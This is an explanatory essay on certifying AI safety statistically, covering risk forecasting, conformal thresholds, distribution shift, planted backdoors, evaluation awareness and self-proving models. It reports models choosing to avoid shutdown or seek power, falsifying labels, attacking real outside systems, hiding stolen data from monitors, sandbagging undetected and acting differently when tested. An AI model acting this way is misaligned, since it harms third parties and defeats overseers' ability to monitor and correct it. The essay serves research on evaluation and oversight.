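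For example, suppose the worst of 100 queries has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁶, and the worst of 1,000 has 10⁻⁴. If the scores follow a straight line, each tenfold increase in queries multiplies the exponent by the same factor, here two-thirds. The forecast probability is then about 0.2% for the worst of 10,000 queries, 1.7% for the worst of 100,000 and 6.5% for the worst of a million.

In one set of experiments, researchers asked several Claude models for instructions for making dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used up to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among as many as 90,000 queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value in 72% of cases, but the average error was a factor of about 50, so some of the remaining forecasts were far off. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler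 method that fitted a standard curve to all the scores.

Other experiments are closer to how language models are used as agents, which take actions as well as answer questions. Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions that give a model its role, such as a sales or medical assistant. They gave the model multiple-choice questions in which one option was to seek power, avoid being shut down, or copy its own parameters elsewhere. Their forecasts of the highest probability of choosing such an option were off by 0.05 on average. They were off by 0.14 in the cases that matter most, where no prompt in the smaller test had made that option the more likely choice. Jones and colleagues caution that choices in a small set of artificial questions may not match what a model does in open-ended work.

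Many low probabilities can also add up to a serious risk. If each of 100,000 queries has a one in 100,000 chance of a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 63%. Jones and colleagues found this pattern in their data.

The forecasts are useful warnings, but they cannot certify a model because they have no margin of error. They also depend on only ten queries and on a linear trend that may not hold beyond the data. They were tested on at most 1,000 times as many queries as the evaluation used, far fewer than the billions a deployed model may receive. Jones and colleagues also assume that test queries come from the same distribution as deployment queries, and that attackers do not adapt to the model's answers.

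### Evaluating a policy from old logs

A company that already runs one policy can use that policy's records to evaluate a new one without letting it act, a method called off-policy evaluation. The method uses the same weights as importance sampling, so a record counts for more or less depending on whether the new policy would have chosen the recorded action more or less often than the old one did.

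Suppose that at each junction the old robot turned left or right with equal probability, while the new one turns left with probability 0.9. A recorded left turn gets a weight of 0.9/0.5 = 1.8, and a right turn gets 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. The weight of a trip is the product of the weights of its turns, so the weight of a ten-turn trip can range from about one in ten million to about 357.

A few trips with very high weights therefore determine the estimate. In this example, 1,000 recorded trips with ten turns each give only about as much information as seven trips by the new robot. With 100 turns per trip, no practical number of recorded trips would be enough. The problem is worse for a language-model agent because it chooses among an enormous number of possible texts at every step.

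The old policy must also have sometimes taken every action the new one might take, and the log must record how likely each action was. If the old robot never entered unlit aisles, its log contains no evidence about what happens there. A developer can fill the gap with a learned model of the warehouse, but the result then depends on that model. Off-policy evaluation works best for short tasks and new policies that are similar to the old one.

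### Setting a threshold for caution

Unlike the methods above, which evaluate a policy as it is, conformal risk control adjusts how cautious a system is until its average error is below a chosen limit. For example, a language-model agent might give each task a confidence score, act alone if the score is above a threshold λ, and otherwise ask a person. Raising λ never increases the number of tasks on which the agent acts alone and makes a mistake.

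The developer collects *n* tasks with known correct outcomes and calculates *R*(λ), the average loss on them at each threshold. Here the loss is 1 if the agent acts alone and gets the task wrong, and 0 otherwise. To keep the expected loss below a limit α, the developer chooses the lowest λ for which

(*n* × *R*(λ) + *B*)/(*n* + 1) ≤ α,

where *B* is the largest possible loss on one task, in this case 1. With 999 tasks and a limit of 1%, the threshold may allow at most nine errors, because (9 + 1)/1,000 = 1%.

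The extra *B* stands for the loss on the next task. That loss is unknown, so the formula uses the largest possible value, which makes the chosen threshold at least as cautious as one based on all 1,000 outcomes. If the tasks are exchangeable, meaning that any order of them is equally likely, the next task is no more likely to be one of the errors than any other. Its expected loss is therefore at most 1%. This bound holds for any agent and any confidence score, but a poor score makes the agent ask for help more often.

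The guarantee is an average over the sets of 999 tasks that the developer might have collected, so with one particular set the agent's true error rate may be higher than 1%. If the scores vary continuously and the limit allows nine errors, the true rate exceeds 1% for nearly half of the possible sets and 1.5% for about 7% of them. A developer who wants 95% confidence about the threshold actually in use needs a stricter rule. Even if the agent makes no errors on the 999 tasks, the developer can claim an error rate of at most 0.1% on average, but only at most 0.3% with 95% confidence, by the 3/*n* rule.

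Second, it averages over the tasks themselves, so all the errors may fall on one kind of task, as they could with the crouching workers. If one task in 100 involves deleting files, an agent can confidently delete the wrong ones every time and still meet the 1% limit, provided it makes no errors on other tasks.

The developer can give serious errors a larger loss, but this raises *B*. If a wrong deletion has a loss of 1,000 and the limit on the average loss is 1, the developer needs at least 999 tasks even if the agent makes no errors on them. The developer could instead set a separate threshold for deletions, but collecting 999 deletions at their natural frequency would take about 100,000 tasks. The guarantee would still be an average over all deletions, whether of temporary files or of the only copy of someone's accounts.

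## Why good test results may not carry over to deployment

A statistical guarantee requires trials drawn from the deployment distribution. Before release, a developer can only guess at that distribution, and a robot that passed 3,000 encounters in one warehouse will face a different mix of encounters in the next. A simple bound shows how much of the guarantee still holds in the new warehouse.

Let *P* be the distribution of encounters in testing, *Q* the distribution in use, and *F* the set of encounters in which the robot fails. The total variation distance *d* is the largest difference between the probabilities that *P* and *Q* give to any one set of encounters. Since *F* is such a set,

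*Q*(*F*) ≤ *P*(*F*) + *d*.

By the 3/*n* rule, 3,000 trials without a failure show with 95% confidence that the failure rate in testing is below 0.1%. If those trials covered only the day shift, 2% of encounters in use happen at night, and nothing else differs, then *d* is 2% and the limit rises to 2.1%. Ten times as many daytime trials would lower the limit only to 2.01%, because *d* would stay the same. A robot that fails in every night-time encounter would have a failure rate of at least 2% in use, close to the limit, and no number of daytime trials could distinguish it from one that works perfectly at night.

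A second bound is more useful when the situations stay the same and only their frequencies change. If no encounter is more than *k* times as common in use as in testing, the failure rate is at most *k* times as high. For example, if open days make some encounters up to three times as common, the limit on the failure rate rises from 0.1% to 0.3%, and running more trials still lowers it. The bound doesn't help if use includes an encounter that could never have occurred in testing, because no finite *k* is large enough.

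Both *d* and *k* are hard to measure, even with some data from the new site. Two sets of camera images share no identical image, so counting exact matches would put *d* at 100% even if both sets came from the same aisle on the same day. A developer can instead train a program to tell test images from site images. If it is right 60% of the time on an equal mix, *d* is at least 2 × 0.6 − 1, or 20%. If it does no better than chance, *d* may be small, or a better program might be able to tell the images apart.

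### The coin at the end of the level

CoinRun is a simple video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to reach a coin while avoiding enemies and obstacles. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained neural networks to play it from the pixels on the screen. Reaching the coin earned 10 points, and nothing else earned any. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall.

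The trained agents reached the coin reliably. When the researchers moved the coin to a random accessible place, the agents still avoided the obstacles and ran to the end of the level, but they generally ignored the coin. Langosco and colleagues call this *goal misgeneralisation*, because the policy keeps its skills in the new setting but acts as if it were pursuing a different goal. This is more worrying than a loss of skill, because a skilled policy can do more damage.

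A developer could have tested these agents on a million more levels of the original kind and correctly certified a very low failure rate on them. But when the coin is placed at random, it is rarely at the far end, so *d* is close to 100% and the bound guarantees nothing.

A program generated the levels with varied layouts so that the networks couldn't memorise a route, but running right and getting the coin earned the same reward in every layout. When Langosco and colleagues moved the coin in just 2% of the training levels, running right sometimes missed it, and the agents became much better at going for the coin. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the original failure and found that training with coins anywhere in the last 20% of the level was enough for an agent to find coins anywhere. The training therefore didn't have to include every position, but somebody had to suspect that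 position mattered. The warehouse robot's developers would similarly have had to think of people crouching.

In another experiment, an agent learned to reach a yellow line in a maze, then faced a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It went to the gem 89% of the time. Neither choice was clearly right. The training reward did not determine whether colour or shape mattered, so a perfect training record was consistent with both.

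Further learning in the new setting can help. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that an agent that kept learning on levels with moved coins, without any reward there, generalised correctly. This approach requires access to the new situations, and the changed policy needs new tests.

### Faults that no efficient test can find

CoinRun agents fail visibly when someone moves the coin, but a dishonest trainer can plant a fault that is much harder to find. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a bank that pays an outside firm to train a program for approving loans. The firm keeps a secret key that lets it reverse the program's decision on any application by changing the application slightly.

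They prove two theorems about whether the bank could find out. Both concern efficient tests, meaning those that remain tractable as the problem grows.

The first assumes that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Nobody has proved this, but most of modern cryptography depends on it. If it holds, every training method has a faulty counterpart, and no efficient test can tell the two methods' models apart by running them. Without the key, nobody can feasibly find even one input on which the faulty model and the original give different outputs.

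In the second theorem, the bank has all the parameters and the training data. For one training method, called random Fourier features, no efficient test can tell a faulty network from an honestly trained one if certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, are hard to solve in the worst case.

The bank's ordinary test results can still be accurate for normal applicants, because inputs that trigger the fault are extremely rare among their applications. The measured error rate no longer applies once somebody with the key chooses the inputs.

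The second theorem also limits mathematical verifiers. A network is robust if slight changes to an input never reverse its output. Even if a training method of this kind always produces robust networks, a sound and efficient verifier must reject almost all of them, because it must reject the faulty copies and can't tell the two apart. A verifier can avoid this only by taking far longer.

Both theorems assume a malicious trainer, so they don't show that ordinary training produces hidden faults. The second also uses a much simpler training method than those used for current language models. The method fits only the final layer of a small network and leaves the rest at random values. The trainer plants the fault by tampering with the random numbers.

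In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) proves that this protection disappears if the attacker can influence training only through the labels on examples. Those examples must teach the model a secret rule for when to misbehave, so a defender with as many correctly labelled examples can run the same training and recover the rule. If the rule is too hard to learn from examples, the attacker can't install it that way either. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the attacker's and defender's success rose together when the rule was learnable, and both stayed at chance when it was not.

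This helps a defender who already has examples of the trigger, but an examiner who receives an unfamiliar model usually has none. Kaneko distinguishes recovering a trigger from detecting that one exists.

### Models that recognise tests

A model may also behave differently in tests even if nobody has planted a fault in it. Researchers call a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested *evaluation awareness*. According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), Needham and colleagues showed in 2025 that leading models could tell records of evaluations from records of ordinary use.

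Researchers usually measure how often a model recognises a test by reading its chain of thought, the text in which it works through a problem before answering, and counting the runs that mention a test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the document on risks and test results that accompanied the company's September release, gives figures from two very different settings. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, ran Astra in six artificial environments designed to provoke misconduct. OpenAI took 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff and had Astra redo the last turn of each conversation, while another model simulated the software tools' replies.

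| Setting | Model | Runs with stated awareness |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo's environments, very high reasoning effort | GPT-5.5 | 27.7% |
| Apollo's environments, very high reasoning effort | GPT-6 Astra | 41.1% |
| Apollo's environments, maximum reasoning effort | GPT-6 Astra | 50.6% |
| OpenAI's simulated coding tasks | GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.8% |
| OpenAI's simulated coding tasks | GPT-6 Astra | 9.6% |
| The original coding tasks | Several | 0.76% |

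The two settings aren't strictly comparable, but it makes sense that tasks from real work look less like tests than scenes built to tempt a model do. The last row is a useful check because its tasks were real, so any suspicion that they were tests was mistaken.

Measurements of evaluation awareness based on a model's text omit awareness that the model doesn't express. Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5 describes rates of evaluation awareness as significant and "not always verbalized". Its card for Claude Sonnet 5 reports significantly higher stated awareness than in earlier models. Anthropic measured this from the model's text too.

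A model's awareness of being tested matters to a certificate only if it changes the model's behaviour, and there is some evidence that it does. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* cites work by Hua and colleagues, who altered a model's activations, the numbers a network computes on the way to its output. This reduced behaviour linked to evaluation awareness and made the model act more as it would in deployment. In OpenAI's simulation, Astra received 34 flags for serious misconduct, 53% fewer than the 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The drop was about 57% among tasks where neither model mentioned a test, so stated awareness doesn't seem to explain the improvement, though unstated awareness still could.

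In Apollo's simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. When the instructions explained the harm that false labels would cause, Astra falsified none in 20,000 runs. By the 3/*n* rule, that would limit the rate to 0.015% in runs of the same kind. Apollo nevertheless judged that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way, because of the evaluation awareness rates and because it had only three days to test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* cites an Anthropic report in which an outside evaluator declined to assess a model's alignment, also because of evaluation awareness.

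Discarding the runs in which the policy mentions a test only partly solves the problem. If 1,000 runs have no failures and the policy mentions a test in half of them, the other 500 support an upper limit on the failure rate of 0.6% instead of 0.3%. But the policy may have recognised the test in some of those 500 without saying so, and they may also be unusual in other ways, for example because the tasks were easier and needed less reasoning.

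More realistic tests are a better remedy, as the total variation bound shows. A policy can respond only to what it observes. If *d* measures the distance between everything the policy observes in tests and everything it observes in use, the bound holds even for a policy that behaves well only when it detects a test. OpenAI checked the realism of its simulation by showing GPT-5.6 Sol pairs of original and simulated runs and asking it to pick the original. The model chose Astra's simulated run 42.6% of the time, fairly close to the 50% expected from guessing. A stronger judge might do better, so this result doesn't put an upper limit on *d*.

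### Many behaviours fit the same results

Even a very realistic test is finite. Marcus Arvan, a philosopher at the University of Tampa, argues from this that nobody can establish that a language model is aligned. In Scientific American's *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals*, which presents the argument of a paper in the journal *AI & Society*, Arvan compares two rules. One is to tell humans the truth, and the other is to tell them the truth until gaining power over them at midnight on 1 January 2026, and then to lie. All the evidence before that date fits both rules. Because there are infinitely many rules of the second sort, Arvan concludes that safety tests offer at best an illusion of safety.

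Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, gives a more careful version. An evaluation observes a policy's behaviour on a finite set of interaction histories. The theorem has three assumptions:

- the evaluator sees behaviour only on those histories;
- a policy may respond to signals that are correlated with being in a test;
- two candidate policies behave identically on the tested histories and differently on some others.

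The two policies then produce the same distribution of test results, so no rule for judging those results can distinguish the policies, and repeating the same tests doesn't help.

The proof is short because the conclusion follows almost entirely from the third assumption, as Agarwal's does from a similar one. It holds whether or not either policy responds to signs of a test, so the theorem applies equally to CoinRun. The substantive question is whether trained systems actually come in such pairs. Santos-Grueiro offers an example, a small Llama model fine-tuned to comply perfectly when a prompt clearly signals a test and less reliably when the same signal is implicit. This shows that such a policy is possible and fairly easy to make, but not how often ordinary training produces one.

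Santos-Grueiro also illustrates the theorem with an agent that must cross a bridge over lava. The bridge has blue guardrails in all 1,000 test layouts, but in deployment it has them only half the time. One policy avoids lava everywhere, while another takes the safe path when it sees many guardrails and a risky shortcut when it doesn't. The two policies have the same test records, but a tester who removed the guardrails from a few layouts would see the difference.

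Unlike Arvan, Santos-Grueiro calls the result conditional and derives a limit on the damage. Let *I* be the mutual information between what the policy observes and whether it is in a test. It measures how much the observations reveal, on average, and is zero if they reveal nothing. When tests and real use are equally likely, the total variation distance between the policy's behaviour in the two settings is at most

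√(2 × *I*).

This bound can be loose. If one case in 100 in deployment contains a clue that never appears in tests, and everything else matches, behaviour can differ by at most 1%, by the same reasoning as for the night shift, but the formula gives about 8%. Both limits are reasons to remove whatever distinguishes tests from deployment.

### Why some behaviours are more likely than others

One reply to Arvan is that all reasoning from experience has this problem. In the 1950s the philosopher Nelson Goodman coined the word "grue" for things that are green if examined before some future date and otherwise blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, yet nobody expects emeralds examined after that date to be blue. Engineers likewise keep building with steel, although its past behaviour also fits a rule under which its properties change next year. Arvan proposes controlling AI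 systems through policing and social incentives, as people do with one another, but the past success of those methods also fits a rule under which they stop working next year.

The reply refutes the claim that finite evidence is worthless. But a certificate also requires a reason to expect good behaviour in particular, and the usual reasons vary in strength.

A preference for simple rules makes Arvan's example less likely, because a rule with a built-in date needs extra machinery that earns no reward during training. But the simplest rule that fits may be wrong. In CoinRun, running right was apparently easier to learn than finding the coin, and Langosco and colleagues expect that when a policy learns a substitute for a goal, the substitute will generally be easier to learn than the goal. A policy can also earn more reward by behaving well only under observation if trainers check only some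 runs and the policy can tell which.

Training history is more informative. Someone who knew that every coin in training lay at the right-hand end could have predicted the ambiguity without running the agent. A developer can also test whether what a policy learned carries over to situations that were not in training. OpenAI took very hard problems from ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises, and altered the surrounding system to include an easier but forbidden way to get the answer. GPT-5.6 Sol made a substantial attack on the forbidden target in 55.4% of runs, and Astra did so in none. According to OpenAI, Astra's training had penalised cheating in other tasks but included nothing built to resemble this test.

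That is real evidence of generalisation, but the generalisation was limited. The UK AI Security Institute put Astra in other simulated hacking exercises where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs, about 12%, for instance by trying to insert malicious code into a shared software project. When the instructions explicitly ruled out internet access, it did so in 2 of 500 runs. Two tests of the same restraint therefore gave rates of 0% and 12%, and a small change of wording reduced the second rate thirtyfold.

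A proof can rule out date-dependent rules for some policies. The two-unit braking network has only one input, the closeness of the nearest person, so it can't act differently after midnight. Arvan's argument doesn't apply to a proof that covers every input. Such a proof is much harder for a language model, because its input may mention the date, its permissions or almost anything else.

### Evidence from inside the model

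An examiner with access to a model's parameters can study more than its behaviour. *Interpretability* research tries to explain what the numbers inside a network represent. Arvan dismisses it, arguing that its evidence also comes from a small sample of situations. This objection is partly right, because examiners usually check an interpretation by testing whether it holds on particular inputs, even though they have every parameter.

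CoinRun provides a simple example of what internal evidence can add. The training method used two components, an *actor* that chooses moves and a *critic* that estimates future reward. Langosco and colleagues ran the critic on images of levels with and without the coin. Its estimates rose near the end of the level, and the coin made no discernible difference. This test would have given an examiner a clear warning before any coins were moved.

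The critic's estimates did not reliably predict what the actor would do. They were highest beside the end wall, which suggests a policy of going to the wall and staying there. But when the researchers made the wall passable, the actor walked through it in all 114 runs that reached it. A correct account of one part of a system can therefore lead to a wrong prediction about the whole system.

Developers have begun to use such methods before release. For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic experimented with sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activations into features that people can try to interpret; attribution graphs, which trace which features led to an output; and activation oracles, which are models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. According to the card for Claude Mythos 5, the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals.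 Anthropic's analysis indicated that the model represented these actions as transgressive while it took them, which would have been hard to learn from behaviour alone. This finding makes simple misunderstanding a less likely explanation, but it doesn't provide a failure rate, and none of these methods can show that a model has no hidden condition under which it misbehaves.

Reasoning traces are easier to read than activations, and they have also been valuable after accidents. An expert quoted in Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) said reading chains of thought was one of the only ways investigators could reconstruct a July 2026 attack by OpenAI's models.

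A model's written reasoning may leave out what influenced its answer. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, argues that monitoring this text misses reasoning that never appears there, and that the card underestimates the model's awareness of being tested. It also says that most of the evaluators were models from the same family, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. The critique claims that some of the card's verdicts are too confident, but not that the model is unsafe.

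OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that this source of evidence has become weaker. Astra's *monitorability*, the extent to which a monitor can detect misconduct, is lower than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI measures it by having a second model answer questions about what Astra did, based on only the chain of thought, only the actions, or everything. Astra's chains of thought are shorter, more often empty, and include less incriminating information. The difference mostly disappears when OpenAI compares chains of similar length, but not in every test. In some health questions, a change the researchers made to the task altered Astra's answers, but the reason given in its chain of thought looked unrelated to the change.

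Astra can also control its reasoning text better than earlier models. It sometimes wrote much less when told that a monitor would read the text, and it could underperform on a test without being caught when instructed to. OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides messages inside ordinary-looking reasoning, and stresses that most of the evidence of evasion comes from tests in which the model was told to evade.

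However, monitors that saw only the actions did better on Astra than on its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In one test, this was because Astra hid stolen figures in conspicuous blocks of code, while GPT-5.6 Sol used subtler methods, such as the first letters of lines. OpenAI attributes the higher score to Astra being worse at concealment, not less inclined to it.

Lower monitorability also makes the awareness figures harder to interpret. If a later model mentions being tested in 5% of runs instead of 50%, it may be recognising fewer tests or just writing down less of its reasoning. OpenAI warns that similar declines in monitorability in future models would soon make it much less confident that its present monitors could detect many forms of misconduct.

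### When a test environment differs from its description

A test may also not be what the testers think it is. In July 2026, several OpenAI models attacked the real systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI traces the incident to difficult ExploitGym problems, which it later used to build its test with the forbidden target. Models from other developers have also acted outside the limits of their tasks in security incidents.

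Calling a test network "isolated" is an assumption about the test environment, and it can be wrong. If the network has a route to the outside, the testers are running a deployment without the safeguards they would want for one. They will also mislabel their results, because they believe they are recording what the model does when it can't affect anyone.

A policy that misbehaves only when it believes it is being tested is still dangerous, because it may mistake a real system for a simulated one. The UK AI Security Institute found that Astra often considered whether its environment was simulated, and sometimes correctly identified flaws in the simulation. Astra's attacks on outside targets would be weaker evidence of real-world danger if it attacked only when it had correctly concluded that the targets were fake. But the institute notes that in earlier incidents, before acting, models from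 other developers wrongly stated that parts of their environment were simulated.

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI isolated its training and evaluation runs more strictly. It also extended monitoring to every run in which Astra uses tools, including tests, with people on call who can stop a run.

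## Evidence that the learner supplies and a weaker checker can verify

A certificate for a whole policy has to cover every situation the policy might meet, including those that no test resembled. A proof attached to a single answer has to cover only that answer. Suppose a trained model outputs 53 as the greatest common divisor of 212 and 159. Three equations are enough to prove it:

212 = 4 × 53, 159 = 3 × 53, 212 − 159 = 53.

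The first two show that 53 divides both numbers. Any number that divides both also divides their difference, which is 53, so no common divisor is larger than 53. The checker does two multiplications and a subtraction. The proof holds whether the model found 53 by a good method, from memory or by luck.

Greatest common divisors are quick to compute, so the checker saves little work here, but it can save far more on other problems. One multiplication confirms that 8,051 = 83 × 97, but finding the two factors takes a search, and for products with many hundreds of digits nobody knows a practical way to find them on an ordinary computer. A warehouse manager can add up 30 travel times to check that a proposed order of 30 deliveries finishes by noon, although there are about 10³² possible orders.

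### Proof by questioning

Some true claims have no known short proof, such as the claim that *no* order of deliveries finishes by noon. An interactive proof can sometimes help by having a checker, called the verifier, send randomly chosen questions to an untrusted prover.

In a standard illustration, a seller tells a colour-blind examiner that two otherwise identical balls have different colours. The examiner hides the balls, flips a coin to decide whether to swap them, shows them again and asks whether she swapped them. If the colours differ, the seller can always answer correctly. If they are the same, the seller can only guess, and the chance of 20 correct guesses in a row is about one in a million. Twenty correct answers therefore convince the examiner that the colours differ, even though she cannot see the difference.

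In an interactive proof, completeness means that an honest prover can convince the verifier of every correct answer. Soundness means that no prover, however powerful, can convince the verifier of an incorrect answer with probability above some small number *s*, called the soundness error. Adi Shamir proved that every yes-or-no problem a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory has an interactive proof with a fast verifier. However, the honest prover may need an impractical amount of computing time.

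### Models that prove each answer

In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) train the model itself to be the prover. A *Self-Proving* model gives an answer and then responds to the verifier's questions about it. Its verifiability is the share of inputs from a given distribution on which the verifier accepts its answer. If a model's verifiability is 96% and the verifier's soundness error is 1%, the model must be correct on at least 95% of inputs.

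Verifiability is an average over inputs, like the failure rates that testers measure, whereas soundness holds for every input and every model. Someone who receives an accepted answer therefore doesn't need to know how common such questions were in training, whether training converged, or whether the developer planted a fault. Distribution shift can reduce the share of answers that the model proves, but it can't raise the chance that the verifier accepts any particular wrong answer.

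Transcript Learning, one of two training methods that Amit and colleagues give, trains the model to imitate records of conversations in which the verifier accepted. A developer can produce these records by running an honest prover, if the prover is fast enough, or by choosing solutions first and building problems from them. For example, the developer can multiply chosen primes together, add 1 and test whether the result is prime. If it is, the developer has a large prime *p* and already knows the factors of *p* − 1, which help to prove that *p* is prime.

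The second method, Reinforcement Learning from Verifier Feedback, needs no such records. The model produces its own answers and proofs, the developer runs the verifier on them, and training reinforces only those the verifier accepts. If the model never succeeds at the start, training has nothing to reinforce, so Amit and colleagues suggest beginning with Transcript Learning.

A transformer with about six million parameters was trained to compute the greatest common divisors of numbers up to 10,000 and prove its answers. After Transcript Learning, nearly all of its answers were correct, but it proved only about 60% of them. Verifier feedback raised the proved share to about 78%. Training on transcripts that also included the intermediate steps of the calculation raised it to about 96%.

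The paper also proves that Transcript Learning converges, on average, to a model that proves all but a fraction ε of its answers. The number of samples needed grows with 1/ε² and with the square of the proof's length. The theorem assumes that suitable parameters exist and that the chance of reproducing an accepted transcript is a concave function of the parameters, so training can't get stuck on a lower peak. Deep networks generally don't have this concavity, and Amit and colleagues offer the theorem as intuition. A failed assumption matters less here than it does for a stopping rule, because if training stops too early, the verifier rejects more answers but its checks remain just as sound.

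Even a small soundness error *s* matters under heavy use, but reducing it takes little extra computation. If the verifier requires each answer to pass twice, with fresh random questions each time, *s* falls from one in a million to one in a trillion.

According to Amit and colleagues, developers have since widely adopted verifier feedback under the name reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards. This training doesn't by itself make a model Self-Proving, because a program can often score training answers by comparing them with an answer key. A new question has no key, so the user can rely only on the model's average accuracy unless the model also supplies a proof that a verifier can check.

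For the warehouse robot, the policy could attach a braking calculation to each proposed movement, and a shield could check the calculation and brake if the check failed. This shield would depend on the same assumptions about floors and people as any other. A requirement such as "does not mislead the user" is harder to check because nobody can program a verifier for it. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) notes that Self-Proving models rely on hand-written verifiers, and studies trained ones instead. A trained verifier could cover more kinds of question, but it is also a learned system, so somebody would have to establish its soundness.

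### Proving that no better model exists

A customer may also want evidence about a model as a whole. Suppose a developer's braking rule is wrong in 12% of encounters. The customer can confirm the 12% with a modest sample, but not whether another rule of the same kind would be wrong in only 1%. To find that out without help, the customer would have to repeat the training.

Goldwasser, Rothblum, Shafer and Yehudayoff introduced *PAC verification* for this problem in 2021. A verifier checks an untrusted prover's claim that a model is close to the best in a known class, using less data than the prover has.

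For example, a robot might follow a rule of the form "brake if the nearest person is closer than *t* metres". The developer chooses *t* = 2 and reports that in 6% of encounters the person is closer than 2 metres but the robot doesn't need to brake, perhaps because there is a barrier between them. In another 6% the person is further away but the robot does need to brake, perhaps because the person is running. The developer's rule is therefore wrong 12% of the time. Any rule with *t* above 2 brakes needlessly in the whole first group, and any rule with *t* at or below 2 fails to brake in the whole second group. Every rule of this form is therefore wrong at least 6% of the time, so the developer's error rate is at most twice the lowest achievable with such a rule. To check this, the customer only has to estimate how often the two kinds of encounter occur.

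The saving grows if each of *d* aisles has its own threshold. A learner needs a number of samples proportional to *d*, because it has to find a good threshold for every aisle. Goldwasser and her co-authors showed that the number a verifier needs grows roughly with √*d*, so for 10,000 aisles it is proportional to 100 instead of 10,000. Detecting that a given list of frequencies is wrong takes fewer samples than estimating the whole list. *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers* (2026) shows that PAC verification in general is closely related to checking data against a described distribution.

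Saachi Mutreja and Jonathan Shafer later proved that a verifier can't do much better. It needs at least on the order of √*d*/ε² samples, where *d* is now the VC dimension, a measure of how many different patterns a class of models can fit, and ε is the permitted shortfall from the best model. Ignoring constant factors, if *d* is one million and ε is 1%, verification takes ten million samples and learning takes ten billion. For some classes, including one described in the 2021 paper, verification takes as many samples as learning, up to a logarithmic factor. In another class, the prover has to choose which cases to ask about in order to learn, while the verifier can use random samples.

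An honest prover may also fail a single check by chance. A protocol in *On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning* (2024) therefore runs the check more than 36 × ln(2/δ) times, about 190 for δ = 0.01, and rejects only if more than half of the runs fail.

PAC verification checks whether a trained model is close to the best in its class, but even the best model in the class may be unsafe. A customer who only wants to know whether the failure rate is below some limit can measure it directly, without a prover. The verifier's samples must also come from the deployment distribution, so distribution shift remains a problem.

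Other interactive proofs concern a model's test results. In *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (2026), the model's owner can produce the proof without training the model to be a prover. The number of evaluations this uses grows with 1/*g*² as a gap parameter *g* shrinks. The paper also allows for the owner and the checker scoring the same output differently, as two people reading a chatbot's answer often do.

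### Testing an assumption

Many guarantees rest on unchecked assumptions about the data. For example, a halfspace is a rule that answers "yes" if a weighted sum of its inputs exceeds a threshold, and fast methods for learning one from imperfect data often assume that the inputs follow a normal distribution. *An Efficient Tester-Learner for Halfspaces* (2023) points out that such an assumption can be hard or impossible to verify.

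*Testing distributional assumptions of learning algorithms* (Rubinfeld and Vasilyan, 2022) pairs the learner with a tester that can reject the data. If the inputs are normally distributed, the tester must accept them with high probability. Whenever the tester accepts, the learner's rule must, with high probability, be nearly as accurate as the best halfspace. The tester only has to catch departures from normality that would make the learner fail, not establish that the inputs are normally distributed. It can do this, for instance, by comparing averages of products of a few input coordinates with the values that a normal distribution would give.

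Their method for halfspaces takes time of order *n*^(1/ε⁴), ignoring logarithmic factors in the exponent, where *n* is the number of inputs. For ε = 0.1 that exponent is about 10,000, so the method is only of theoretical interest. *An Efficient Tester-Learner for Halfspaces* gives the first methods whose running time is polynomial in every parameter, but they require restrictions on the errors in the data or give a weaker accuracy guarantee. *Tester-Learners for Halfspaces* (2023) extends the idea to testers that must accept a whole family of distributions, which makes them less likely to reject usable data.

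Testing an assumption can take much more computation than relying on it. Rubinfeld and Vasilyan found settings where learning takes about 2 to the power √*n* steps under the assumption, but any tester-learner pair needs about 2 to the power *n*, where *n* is the number of inputs. Ignoring constants, 100 inputs would take about a thousand steps in the first case and about 10³⁰ in the second.

Dropping the assumption altogether doesn't help much either. According to *Distribution-Robust Halfspace Testing* (2026), testing whether some halfspace fits the data takes nearly as many labelled examples as learning one if the test has to work for every distribution. Such a test therefore saves little over training a model and checking whether it works.

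For the warehouse robot, a tester of this kind would examine the data collected so far, so it can't detect a night shift that starts next year. But the owner could run it again on data from the new shift, and a rejection would show that the old guarantee no longer applies.

### A driving test for values

An examiner could also ask an agent what it prefers. In *Value Alignment Verification*, Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020) look for the shortest set of questions that can determine whether an agent's policy is optimal under a human's reward function, and compare these questions to a driving test.

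The main theorem assumes that the agent is rational, meaning it takes only actions that are best under its own reward function, and that both reward functions are weighted sums of the same known features.

Suppose the features are minutes spent and near misses. The owner's penalty is 1 point for each minute and 50 for each near miss, while the robot's penalties, *p* and *q*, are unknown. The examiner asks two questions:

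- Does the robot prefer a safe route of 4 minutes to a safe route of 10? A "yes" means that *p* is positive.
- Does it prefer a safe route of 10 minutes to a route of 4 minutes with one near miss? A "yes" means that 10*p* is less than 4*p* + *q*, so *q* is more than 6*p*.

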